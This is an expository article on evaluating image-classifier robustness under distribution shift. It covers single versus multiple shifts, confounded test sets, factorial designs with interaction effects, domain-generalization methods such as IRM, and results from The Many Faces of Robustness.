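# Testing robustness across several distribution shifts: why one shift is not enough, and what to conclude when a method helps on only some

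## Distribution shift and how robustness is tested

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested or used on. Models often become less accurate when the data shifts. A tumour detector trained on slides from a few hospitals may do worse at another hospital, where the laboratory stains tissue differently, and a model that identifies animals in photographs may do worse when ecologists set up cameras in a new forest. Researchers have proposed many methods for reducing this loss of accuracy, and they usually support each one with a test on shifted data. The strength of that evidence depends on which shifts the test includes and how many.

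Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, built a dataset of shop fronts cropped from Google StreetView images and trained classifiers to identify which of 20 kinds of business each one showed. All 200,000 training pictures were taken in the United States, Mexico or Canada in 2019 with the same newer camera system. In this example, a classifier's accuracy on new pictures from the same source is its in-distribution (ID) accuracy. Its accuracy on pictures from France is its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, and the difference between the two is the gap. A standard network's error rate rose from 27.2% on the North American pictures to 56.7% on the French ones, a gap of 29.5 percentage points.

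Country, year and camera are factors, meaning properties of the data that can change. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, give the idea a mathematical form (they call factors "attributes"). Each picture x comes with a list of factors y¹, …, yᴷ, one of which is the label that the model has to predict. The probability of meeting a given picture with given factors then splits in two:

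p(x, y¹, …, yᴷ) = p(y¹, …, yᴷ) × p(x | y¹, …, yᴷ)

The first term is how often each combination of factors occurs, and the second is how pictures with that combination look. Wiles and colleagues assume that a shift changes only the first term. For example, France has probability zero in the training data and one in the French test, but what a French pharmacy looks like doesn't depend on the training data. How well the assumption holds depends on the list of factors. "Country" stands in for building style, shop design and probably much else that nobody listed.

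A robustness method is any change to the data, network architecture or training procedure meant to raise out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy.

### The standard experiment

To test a robustness method, researchers usually train a model with it on data from one source, then measure the model's accuracy on new data from that source and on a shifted set, without further training. They do the same for a baseline model trained without the method and compare the results. The baseline is normally trained by empirical risk minimization (ERM), which is ordinary training. ERM finds the model f with the smallest average error on n labelled examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ measures how wrong a single prediction is. It does not use information about where each example came from.

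Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, say that a useful shifted test set needs a clear shift, a well-defined right answer, and enough difficulty that most current models struggle. White noise would be a clear shift for a model trained on photographs, but it has no right answer because it contains no object to recognise. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) also selected for difficulty in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with shifts from real applications. They kept only shifts that cause a large drop in performance and left out several others, including one across locations in autonomous driving, because performance did not fall appreciably. The performance drops in such a collection therefore don't measure how often real shifts do harm.

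In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compare two hypothetical models. Model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one; model B scores 90% and 76%. B is more accurate on both tests, but Taori and colleagues would call A more robust because it loses 5 points to the shift while B loses 14. Someone choosing a model to use on the shifted data would presumably still take B. They found that in many cases, a better score on shifted data was just what one would expect from a better score on ordinary data. They therefore measure effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on shifted data above what its accuracy on ordinary data predicts.

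A small drop in performance under a shift doesn't by itself show that a model is robust, because a model that already performs poorly can't get much worse. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for models that forecast the paths of moving objects, therefore compares each model with a naive predictor that is given neither the map nor the other objects, and with the same model trained without the shift.

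The shifted set may also be harder in itself. Koh and colleagues give the example of a detector that looks for wheat heads, first in European fields and then in North American ones. Densely packed heads are harder to pick out, so if the North American fields are denser, part of the drop would remain even for a model trained on them. Their remedy is to train a second model on a mixture that includes data from the new place, and to test both models on the same set. For the shop fronts, that would mean adding French pictures to the training data. Without such a control, some unknown part of the 29.5 points may be due to French shops being hard for any classifier to tell apart.

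### Synthetic and natural shifts

Taori and colleagues call a shift synthetic if someone modified existing images specifically to test robustness, and natural if the test uses only unmodified images. The French shop fronts are a natural shift, whereas blurred copies of the North American ones would be synthetic.

Much of the work on both kinds starts from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes of object. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) created the synthetic test set ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's validation photographs at five levels of severity. They ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how well a model handles corruptions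 it wasn't trained on. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built ImageNetV2 from new, unedited photographs. They repeated ImageNet's original collection procedure, using the same photo-hosting website and a similar period, and models' accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower than on the original validation photographs.

Editing gives an exact, repeatable shift that anyone can apply to any image. However, web-scale training collections already contain blurred pictures and compression artefacts, so most of ImageNet-C is no longer out-of-distribution for a model trained on them. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six new distortions for that reason in *LAION-C*. The same problem applies to natural test sets, because "out-of-distribution" describes a relation between test data and one model's training data. The French shop fronts, for example,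 would not be new to a classifier trained on pictures from all over Europe.

Natural shifts are closer to the conditions in which models are used, but it is often unclear what changed. Recht and colleagues tried to build a new test set that matched the original, yet model accuracy still dropped substantially. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate photographs, accuracies returned almost exactly to their original levels, and they concluded that their new images were slightly harder. Taori and colleagues point to an experiment in which people did about equally well on the two sets, so if the new photographs are harder, they are harder for models in a way that barely affects people.

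Researchers still use the labels "natural" and "synthetic", though somewhat loosely. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) lists ImageNetV2 as natural and ImageNet-C as synthetic, as expected, but for CIFAR-100, another labelled image dataset, it lists the ordinary test set as the "natural shift". Researchers also disagree about whether robustness to edited images carries over to unedited ones.

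Three WILDS datasets, all with natural shifts, appear often in this literature. Koh and colleagues reported the scores below for models trained with ERM.

| Dataset | Task | What changes | ID score | OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Detect tumour in patches of lymph-node tissue | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| iWildCam | Name the species in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras | Camera and its location | 47.0 | 31.0 |
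| fMoW | Name the building type or land use in satellite images | Year and world region | 48.6 | 32.3 |

The rows use different measures: accuracy for Camelyon17, a score that weights rare and common species equally for iWildCam, and accuracy in the worst-performing world region for fMoW. Only the fMoW comparison includes the control for a harder test set. When Koh and colleagues repeated the same training on Camelyon17, OOD accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.4 points, so a three-point gain in a single run may be noise.

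### The main families of methods

Hendrycks and colleagues tested four families of methods that appear in most of the studies. Larger models have more adjustable parameters; the image network ResNet-50 has about 25 million, and ResNet-152 has about 60 million. Self-attention adds modules that help a network relate distant parts of a picture. Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the training images. For example, AugMix applies a series of simple random operations, such as moving the image or reducing its range of colours, and style transfer repaints photographs to look like artworks.

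Pretraining means training a model on a larger and more varied collection before training it on the task itself. In the same study, these collections ranged from about 14 million labelled images to about a billion pictures from Instagram. CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, is also a pretrained model. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that on many shifts its accuracy falls substantially less than that of earlier models.

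Domain-generalization algorithms need training data from several sources, or domains, with each example labelled by domain. They look for patterns that hold in every domain, in the hope that these will also hold in a new one. CORAL penalises differences between domains in the mean and covariance of the features the network computes. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features for which the same final classifier is the best choice in every domain. Group DRO concentrates training on the domain where the model currently does worst. In the shop-front case, the domains might be the United States, Mexico and Canada, but patterns common to those countries might still not hold in France.

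Domain generalization algorithms have a poor record against ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared eight of them with ERM on seven datasets under equal conditions, and none beat ERM's average by more than one point. Koh and colleagues found much the same with CORAL, IRM and Group DRO on most of WILDS. The clear exception was a dataset of online comments on which models did worst on a group that was a minority in the training data. Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group there from 56% to 70%. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes the gains in earlier papers largely to inconsistent evaluation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz were more cautious, and allowed that some algorithms might still beat ERM if tuned as carefully.

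Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's tables show how the method of choosing an algorithm's settings can affect which algorithm appears best. On Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the link between colour and digit changes from one domain to another, ERM scored 52.0% and IRM 51.8% when the settings were chosen using data from the training domains. When they were chosen using data from the test domain, ERM scored 58.5% and IRM 70.2%. The second pair of scores alone would make IRM look like a large advance. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept choosing settings this way as a valid benchmark, because it requires access to data that are supposed to be new.

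### Several shifts at once

The phrase "several shifts at once" has two meanings. In a multi-shift evaluation, researchers test the same methods on many separate shifts within one study. In the shop-front example, they would test once on pictures from France, once on pictures from an older camera and once on pictures from an earlier year, each time keeping the other factors as they were in training. In a combined shift, two or more factors change together in the same inputs, as in French pictures taken with an older camera in an earlier year.

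In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) illustrate several shifts happening at once with a self-driving car that arrives in a place with different driving etiquette, unfamiliar surroundings and different weather. They note that most earlier studies looked at single shifts, though real datasets often mix them. In iWildCam, the test cameras are in new places, and the number of training images also varies greatly between species. In fMoW, the test images come from later years, and the training set has far fewer images of Africa than of the Americas.

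Testing each change separately can show which ones a method helps with. Testing them together is closer to actual use and can expose problems that appear only when changes coincide, but a bad score on a combined test does not show which change caused it.

Suppose a new kind of data augmentation raises accuracy on the French shop fronts. Wiles and colleagues offer a fairly generous standard for what its inventors may claim. They say that a model that has proved robust to the imaging conditions of different hospitals can go into new hospitals "with confidence". That is reasonable if the new hospitals differ from the old ones in the same ways as the tested ones did, and a buyer would want to know whether they do. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns systems that learn by trial and reward, proposes a stricter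 rule. Researchers who test only some of the relevant conditions should state which ones and limit their claims of robustness to those. By that rule, the inventors may say that their augmentation helped this kind of classifier move from North America to France. To claim that it will also help in Japan, or with a new camera, they would need to know why it helped in France, and the French score alone is consistent with more than one explanation.

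## Why one test set cannot decide between explanations

By 2020, researchers who had tested image classifiers on different kinds of shift had reached conflicting conclusions about what makes a model robust. Hendrycks and colleagues collected seven hypotheses from this literature. Four are that a particular family of methods, such as larger models or data augmentation, improves robustness. The other three are general claims about robustness, and they imply different things about where data augmentation should help. The result on a single test set often fits more than one of these hypotheses.

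### Three hypotheses and their predictions

The texture hypothesis holds that convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard image classifiers, recognise objects mainly by surface texture, such as fur or brickwork, and so fail when texture changes. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) supported it in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* with pictures that combined the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and a ResNet-50 22.1%. The researchers then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose the shape 81% of the time.

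Under the accuracy hypothesis, ID accuracy entirely determines OOD accuracy. Under the no-transfer hypothesis, synthetic remedies, including data augmentation, do not help on natural shifts. Hendrycks and colleagues trace both hypotheses to Taori and colleagues, who made more guarded claims. Taori and colleagues found that training on larger and more varied data sometimes gave robustness that ID accuracy did not predict. They also allowed that a specific synthetic shift might predict behaviour on natural shifts, even though an average over many synthetic shifts did not.

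Suppose an augmentation disrupts texture but leaves ID accuracy unchanged. Under the texture hypothesis, it should help on any test set with changed textures, whether the shift is synthetic or natural. Under the accuracy hypothesis, it should not help on any test set. Under the no-transfer hypothesis, it may help on synthetic shifts but should not help on natural ones.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the resulting problem in prose. The table below reconstructs their argument and adds an example in the upper right cell. It omits the accuracy hypothesis, which predicts no gain in any cell.

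| | Texture changed | Texture mostly unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic shift | ImageNet-C. Texture hypothesis: gain. No-transfer hypothesis: gain. | Photographs rotated by computer. Texture hypothesis: no gain. No-transfer hypothesis: gain possible. |
| Natural shift | Paintings, toys and embroidery of ImageNet objects. Texture hypothesis: gain. No-transfer hypothesis: no gain. | ImageNetV2. Texture hypothesis: no gain. No-transfer hypothesis: no gain. |

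A gain on ImageNet-C can count against the accuracy hypothesis. Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the original and repainted pictures together. Its ID accuracy fell from 76.1% to 74.6%, but its average error on ImageNet-C also fell, from 76.7 to 69.3, on a scale where an early network called AlexNet scores 100. So ID accuracy can't be all that matters for OOD performance, at least for synthetic shifts. But the same gain fits both of the other hypotheses. A failure to improve on ImageNetV2 is even less informative because all three hypotheses predict it.

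Using both test sets does not solve the problem. Suppose the augmentation helps on ImageNet-C and does nothing on ImageNetV2. This result fits the texture hypothesis, because only ImageNet-C changes texture, but it also fits the no-transfer hypothesis, because only ImageNet-C is synthetic. The two possible causes are confounded, meaning that they change together, so the result is not evidence for one over the other. Adding more test sets would not help if every synthetic set changed texture and every natural set left it alone.

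The lower left cell of the table distinguishes between the two hypotheses. Hendrycks and colleagues tested that case with ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 artworks and other renditions covering 200 ImageNet classes, and found that augmentation raised accuracy. This result is stronger evidence against the no-transfer hypothesis than for the texture hypothesis. ImageNet-R is a natural shift, so the improvement is enough to contradict the claim that augmentation never helps on natural shifts. Support for the texture hypothesis would require a test set that changes texture and little else, and a cartoon of a dog usually differs from a photograph in outline, colour and background too.

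### Confounding inside a method

A robustness method can also have two effects at once. Repainting a photograph makes its texture useless as a clue and gives the network more varied pictures to learn from. Either effect could explain the lower error on ImageNet-C.

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the two effects in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* They used a small network, ResNet-18, and 20 ImageNet classes. One version of the network first learned from edge maps, line drawings that a computer extracts from photographs. Edge maps keep an object's shape and remove its texture, but they don't add the variety of painted styles. If reliance on shape is what protects a network, edge maps should work at least as well as repainted pictures.

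In an experiment by Mummadi and colleagues, a stronger preference for shape did not always come with greater robustness to image corruption. On 400 pictures with conflicting shape and texture, the network trained on ordinary photographs went by shape 63 times, the one trained with repainted pictures 144 times and the one trained with edge maps 155 times. Of these two changes to the training data, only the repainted pictures considerably improved performance on corrupted images. Blending photographs with painted edge maps gave the best performance on corrupted images, but strongly reduced the reliance on shape. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that the variety of styles accounts for the robustness and that the preference for shape is a by-product. Twenty classes and one small architecture are a narrow base for a general conclusion, but the experiment does show that robustness can increase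 without a stronger preference for shape.

The evidence that CNNs rely on texture has also been criticised. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out that the conflict pictures spread one object's texture over the whole image, including the background, so texture took up more of the picture than shape. Participants answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they destroyed local shape by cutting the picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the pieces. People kept 76% after the same shuffling.

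Those percentages are not directly comparable, however, because shuffling removed a larger share of the shape than smoothing did of the texture. By the researchers' measurements, smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffled pictures also contain straight cuts that no photograph has, so some of the loss may come from how unusual they look. Geirhos and colleagues had noted the same problem with their silhouettes and line drawings, which differ from photographs in more ways than lacking texture.

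### Test sets with unrecorded changes

The comparison between ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2 is confounded. A single test set can also be confounded if several factors change within it and nobody records which ones. Hendrycks and colleagues say this is common in natural shifts, where time, camera and location may all change in unknown ways.

Recht and colleagues met this problem when they tried to explain why models did worse on ImageNetV2. They split the change in a model's error rate between the original test set S and the new one S′ into three parts:

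L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

L is the error rate, and D and D′ are the sources of the two sets of pictures. The first bracket measures how far researchers had tuned their models to the pictures in the old test set. The second measures a real difference between the sources, and the third measures random variation in which new pictures were chosen.

Chance could not account for the 11 to 14 point drop in accuracy. With 10,000 pictures, a 95% confidence interval extends at most one percentage point either way, and a 99.99% interval at most two. Tuning to the old test set was also an unlikely cause. It would have inflated the most recent models' scores on that set, so progress there would have brought little improvement on the new one. In fact, each extra point of accuracy on the old set went with about 1.1 points on the new set. The remaining explanation was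 a difference between the sources of the two sets.

The argument required results from many models, and it did not identify what had changed in the pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a later analysis by Engstrom and others, who found statistical biases in how the new set was built and estimated that correcting for them would shrink the drop to 3.6%. A method that did well on ImageNetV2 might therefore be handling an unidentified property of the photographs or a side effect of how people selected them.

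Synthetic test sets have fewer hidden changes than natural ones, but they still have some. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C pictures as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a picture with added noise also has slight compression damage. They disclosed this, and the effect is probably small. Natural test sets often have hidden changes that nobody is able to disclose.

### Three designs for a study

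One design is to start from a baseline combination of factors and change one factor at a time, as in the shop-front example. If accuracy falls on pictures from the old camera, the researchers can attribute the drop to the camera with some confidence, provided that no unrecorded factor changed with it.

Researchers can also test a method on several shifts without trying to isolate a factor in each test set. They might use corrupted photographs, artworks, and images from new hospitals and new wildlife cameras. Each result is still hard to interpret alone, but a general hypothesis has to fit all of them, and a quirk of one test set is unlikely to recur in the others. The choice of test sets matters more than their number, as the pairing of ImageNet-C with ImageNetV2 shows.

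A factorial design tests every combination of the factors. For country and camera, it needs four cells: neither changed, only the country changed, only the camera changed, and both changed. The last cell is a combined shift, which a study that changes one factor at a time never includes.

The statistician Ronald Fisher argued for factorial designs in agriculture. In *The Arrangement of Field Experiments* (1926) he rejected the usual advice to investigate one question at a time, and he explained his reasons more fully in *The Design of Experiments* (1935). In a factorial trial of fertilisers, every plot helps estimate the effect of every fertiliser, so the same land yields more information. The trial also shows whether one fertiliser's effect depends on another. Its conclusions are based on a wider range of conditions, because it tests each fertiliser alongside several versions of the others.

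Fisher's second reason concerns interaction, where the effect of one factor depends on the value of another. The accuracies in the following table are invented to show the calculation.

| | New camera | Old camera |
|---|---|---|
| North America | y00 = 80% | y01 = 76% |
| France | y10 = 60% | y11 = 40% |

The interaction is (y11 − y10) − (y01 − y00), which here is (40 − 60) − (76 − 80) = −20 + 4 = −16 percentage points. The old camera lowers accuracy by 4 points in North America and by 20 in France. Changing one factor at a time would show only the 20-point loss from changing the country and the 4-point loss from changing the camera. Subtracting both losses from the original 80% predicts 56% accuracy for French pictures from the old camera, but the true figure in this example is 40%.

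The same formula applies to a method that helps on only some shifts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an augmentation raises accuracy on foggy pictures from 70% to 76% and lowers it on French pictures from 50% to 49%. The interaction between the augmentation and the kind of shift is (49 − 50) − (76 − 70) = −7 points. One test set cannot reveal this interaction, because calculating it requires results from both.

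The size of an interaction depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose an old camera raises the error rate from 5% to 10% in one country and from 20% to 40% in another. Measured in percentage points, the increases are 5 and 20, so the interaction is 15 points. But the error rate doubles in both countries, so there is no interaction when the effect is measured as a ratio. Researchers therefore need to say which scale they use, especially when the baseline accuracies are far apart.

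*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) gives a simple model in which single-factor tests are misleading. A classifier adds up evidence from the object and from shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in training but not under the shift. A shortcut that points to the wrong label counts against the right answer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the object contributes 3 units of evidence, the background 2 and a colour tint 2. If only the background or only the tint points to the wrong label, the total is 3 − 2 + 2 = 3, and the classifier is right. If both do, the total is 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, and it is wrong. The classifier would pass both single-factor tests and fail the combined one, even though its evidence is purely additive.

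Alavi also trained image networks to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four artificial shortcuts: a corner patch, a tint, a border and a faint grating. Because a computer added each shortcut separately, Alavi could test the networks on all 16 combinations.

Few studies can do this, because each added factor multiplies the number of cells. Four factors with three values each make 3⁴ = 81 cells. A one-at-a-time study tests nine of them: the baseline and two other values for each factor. In the remaining 72, at least two factors differ from the baseline. Researchers interested only in pairs of factors could add just the 24 cells where exactly two differ, though finding suitable pictures even for those can be expensive.

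### What training data can and cannot reveal

A similar ambiguity affects the data that domain-generalization algorithms learn from. Their training environments (also called domains) are different from the test shifts discussed so far, which researchers use only to evaluate a model after training.

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that ordinary training data without environment labels is not enough to identify which features are stable. Their example has two environments of equal size, a binary label and two features, which can be pictured as the shape and colour of a handwritten digit. The table shows how often each feature agrees with the label under two different causal models.

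| | Shape agrees, environments 1 and 2 | Colour agrees, environments 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shape is stable | 75% and 75% | 80% and 90% |
| Colour is stable | 80% and 70% | 85% and 85% |

When the two environments are mixed together, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour 85% of the time under both models. The full joint distributions are also identical, with both features agreeing with the label in 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% of cases under either model, so no amount of mixed data can show which model is true. If the environments are labelled, we can tell by checking which feature agrees with the label at the same rate in both.

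Lin and colleagues built both versions as image datasets. In the test data, the unstable feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Test accuracy, shape stable | Test accuracy, colour stable |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL, which guesses the environments | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, which receives the true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

On the first dataset alone, EIIL looks slightly better than IRM and needs less information. EIIL does poorly on the second dataset, which shows that its success came from a built-in assumption that happened to suit the first. ERM does poorly on the first and well on the second because it relies on colour, the better predictor in training. Lin and colleagues prove that, for data of this kind, another causal model can always produce the same mixed distribution with a different set of stable features. An algorithm that works without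 environment labels must therefore rely on some further assumption or information, which Lin and colleagues ask researchers to state.

Labelled environments are not always enough either. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses IRM in a linear model, under the favourable assumption of unlimited data from every environment. IRM finds the best predictor that uses only stable features if there are more training environments than dimensions in which the unstable features can vary. Otherwise, its solution relies on unstable features, and there is even a predictor that uses only unstable features and has a lower training error than the one IRM is supposed to find.

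The digits example has two environments and one unstable feature, so it meets this threshold, although its variables are simpler than those in the theorem. Photographs probably do not meet it, since the shop-front data have three training countries and street scenes can vary in far more than two unstable ways. For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a predictor can look almost perfect by IRM's standard on the training environments and still behave like ERM in a test environment that is sufficiently different. If the unstable features' link to the label reverses in that test environment, the predictor's accuracy is close to zero.

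The number of environments is only a rough guide, because several may be nearly alike. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) measure how much the unstable features differ between environments. In their model, if those features behave the same way in every environment, no amount of data is enough to identify the stable ones. In a simulation, increasing this difference from 0.1 to 0.6 raised the share of stable features an algorithm correctly identified from 20% to 100%. In a separate comparison, ten times as much data raised that share from 70% to 100%. They recommend collecting more varied environments before collecting more data from similar ones. For example, pictures from a fourth North American city might add less than pictures from a Japanese city.

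### Could the failures be due to chance?

A method tested on enough shifts is likely to appear to fail on at least one of them by chance. If a method has no real effect on any of 20 independent test sets, and each test has the usual 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A researcher who searched the results afterwards for a shift on which the method "fails" would therefore have a good chance of finding one.

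Stating the predictions in advance is the best protection. If a hypothesis predicts that a method will help on five specific test sets and not on five others, coin tosses would match all ten predictions about once in a thousand tries. The ImageNet-R test offers some of this protection because the texture hypothesis was published in 2018 and Taori and colleagues posted an early version of their study in late 2019, both before ImageNet-R appeared. Neither included a prediction for artworks, however, so the predictions in the table are still partly a matter of interpretation.

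The confidence intervals that Recht and colleagues report account for the choice of test images but not for differences between training runs, which amounted to several points of OOD accuracy on the tumour dataset Camelyon17. Researchers should therefore train both the method and the baseline several times before saying that the method did harm on a shift.

A correction for multiple comparisons limits the remaining false alarms. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 test sets each result must meet a threshold of 0.25% instead of 5%. Holm's version is less strict. It ranks the results from strongest to weakest and applies a threshold of 0.05/20 to the strongest, 0.05/19 to the next and so on, stopping at the first result that misses its threshold. Alavi uses Holm's version to decide which of many candidate shortcuts a network relies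 on. This version remains valid when the tests are related, as they are on ImageNet-C, where all 15 corruptions start from the same photographs.

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes the significance threshold stricter, which also hides some real effects. If a method lowers accuracy by two points on one shift out of 20, a small study will probably miss it. Finding no significant loss is therefore weak evidence that a method is safe on every shift, unless the error bars are narrow enough to rule out a loss that would matter.

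## Natural test sets that change one recorded attribute

In most natural test sets, it is unclear what has changed. For *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues built four datasets, each with a known main change, and tested the main families of methods on them. They concluded that future research must "study multiple distribution shifts simultaneously", meaning that researchers should evaluate methods on several shifts, not that they should combine the shifts.

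Hendrycks and colleagues posted the first version of the study in June 2020, and the final version appeared at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2021. The final version adds a dataset of blurry photographs to the first version's three new datasets. Its abstract describes a test of methods rather than a test of hypotheses from the literature. It keeps all seven claims but presents four as classes of methods, leaving the texture, accuracy and no-transfer claims as hypotheses. The blurry photographs matter more than the new wording because they allow a direct check of whether gains on ImageNet-C carry over to unedited pictures with a similar defect.

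### The four datasets

ImageNet's annotators were told to collect only photographs, so a model trained on ImageNet has seen few paintings or drawings. To build ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and colleagues searched mainly on Flickr, using terms such as "lighthouse cartoon". Crowd workers picked out the pictures that showed the right object, and graduate students checked the result. The researchers kept only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, partly because some objects rarely appear in art. Radiators, for example, were harder to find than strawberries. They also wanted every mistake to be a gross one. With all 1,000 classes, annotators would have had to tell drawings of Norwich terriers from drawings of Norfolk terriers. ImageNet-R also includes line drawings from an earlier test set, ImageNet-Sketch, so results on the two sets are not fully independent.

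StreetView StoreFronts, the collection of shop fronts described earlier, lists the country, year and camera type for each picture. It has four shifted test sets of 10,000 pictures each: France, the old camera, 2017 and 2018. Each set changes one attribute and keeps the other two as they were in training. The French pictures, for example, date from 2019 and come from the new camera.

DeepFashion Remixed applies the same design to DeepFashion2, a collection of clothing pictures. The 48,000 training pictures show medium-sized, partly hidden garments from the side or back, without zoom. Each of the eight test sets changes one of these attributes, showing garments that are small, large, barely hidden, heavily hidden, seen from the front, not worn by anyone, or photographed with medium or large zoom. Because a picture can show several garments, the score is mean average precision (mAP). For each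 type of garment, the model ranks the pictures by its confidence that they contain it, and the score is higher when the pictures that do contain it come first. A perfect score is 100.

Both datasets select existing pictures instead of editing them, so they control only for the recorded attributes. Hendrycks and colleagues say that neither dataset changes texture, which would rule out texture as an explanation for any loss in performance. This is less certain for the French shops, where they noticed different architecture and shop design, and where building materials may differ too. They found no consistent visible sign of the camera or year.

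Real Blurry Images contains 1,000 Flickr photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, which the researchers found by searching for the class name with "blurry" added. It is a natural counterpart to the computer-generated blur in ImageNet-C.

### DeepAugment

Hendrycks and colleagues also introduced DeepAugment, a new form of data augmentation that passes a picture through a second neural network while disturbing that network's computations. AugMix and similar methods instead apply simple operations to the picture itself.

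The helper is an image-to-image network, which turns one picture into another. The researchers used CAE, which compresses and reconstructs a picture, and EDSR, which increases a picture's resolution. As a training picture passes through the helper, DeepAugment picks operations at random from a hand-written list, such as setting numbers to zero, reversing their sign or transposing them. It applies these operations to the helper's weights, the numbers the helper learned in training, and to the signals at randomly chosen layers. The output is a distorted picture of the same object, so it keeps the original label.

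Each helper produces a distorted copy of the whole training set. The classifier then trains on the clean pictures and both copies together.

The method also worked with untrained, randomly designed helper networks. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from the variety of the distortions rather than from anything the helpers learned, which fits what Mummadi and colleagues found for repainted pictures.

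### Results

The table gives the main results of Hendrycks and colleagues. The first four numeric columns are error rates in per cent, so lower is better. The clothing columns are mAP scores, so higher is better. A dash means the published comparison has no result.

| Method | ImageNet photographs, same 200 classes | ImageNet-R | Shop fronts, ID | Shop fronts, France | Clothing, ID | Clothing, average of eight shifts |
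|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (baseline) | 7.9 | 63.9 | 27.2 | 56.7 | 77.6 | 55.1 |
| Larger model (ResNet-152) | 6.8 | 58.7 | – | – | 80.0 | 57.1 |
| Self-attention | 7.0 | 63.2 | – | – | 77.4 | 55.3 |
| ImageNet-21K pretraining | 7.0 | 62.8 | – | – | 80.8 | 58.3 |
| Speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 | 28.5 | 57.4 | 78.9 | 55.8 |
| Style transfer | 8.9 | 58.5 | 29.9 | 59.3 | 80.2 | 57.1 |
| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 26.6 | 55.4 | 80.4 | 57.3 |
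| DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 30.5 | 59.1 | 79.7 | 56.3 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 | – | – | – | – |

On ImageNet-R, DeepAugment and AugMix together cut the error rate by 10.7 percentage points. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, the smaller of the study's two pretraining collections, cut it by only 1.1 points. The best of these models still misidentified more than half of the renditions.

The researchers also tried adversarial training, in which a network learns from pictures with tiny changes chosen to mislead it. This method had the smallest gap in error rate between ordinary photographs and renditions, 43.5 points, but also the highest error rate on the renditions, 68.6%. The gap was small because the error rate on ordinary photographs had risen to 25.1%.

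Changing the camera or year raised the baseline's error rate on the shop fronts only slightly, from 27.2% to between 27.7% and 28.6%. Changing the country to France roughly doubled the error rate, and no augmentation reduced it much. DeepAugment, the best single method on ImageNet-R, raised the French error rate by 2.4 points. AugMix lowered it by 1.3 points, which is close to the margin of error for a test set of this size.

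On the clothing pictures, gains on shifted (OOD) data mostly tracked gains on ordinary (ID) data. Pretraining raised both the ID score and the average OOD score by 3.2 points, while AugMix raised them by 2.8 and 2.2 points, respectively. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that only ID performance appears to matter in this setting.

That description fits the averages, but results vary more across the individual clothing tests. Pretraining raised the score on garments that nobody was wearing from 50.5 to 63.0. That 12.5-point gain is about half of pretraining's total gain over the eight shifts, and far more than its ID gain would suggest. Style transfer lowered the score on small garments by 1.8 points and raised it on large ones by 3.5. On heavily hidden garments, style transfer added 2.0 points, although it was not designed for hidden objects, while Random Erasure, which deletes rectangles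 from training pictures to imitate them, added 1.4.

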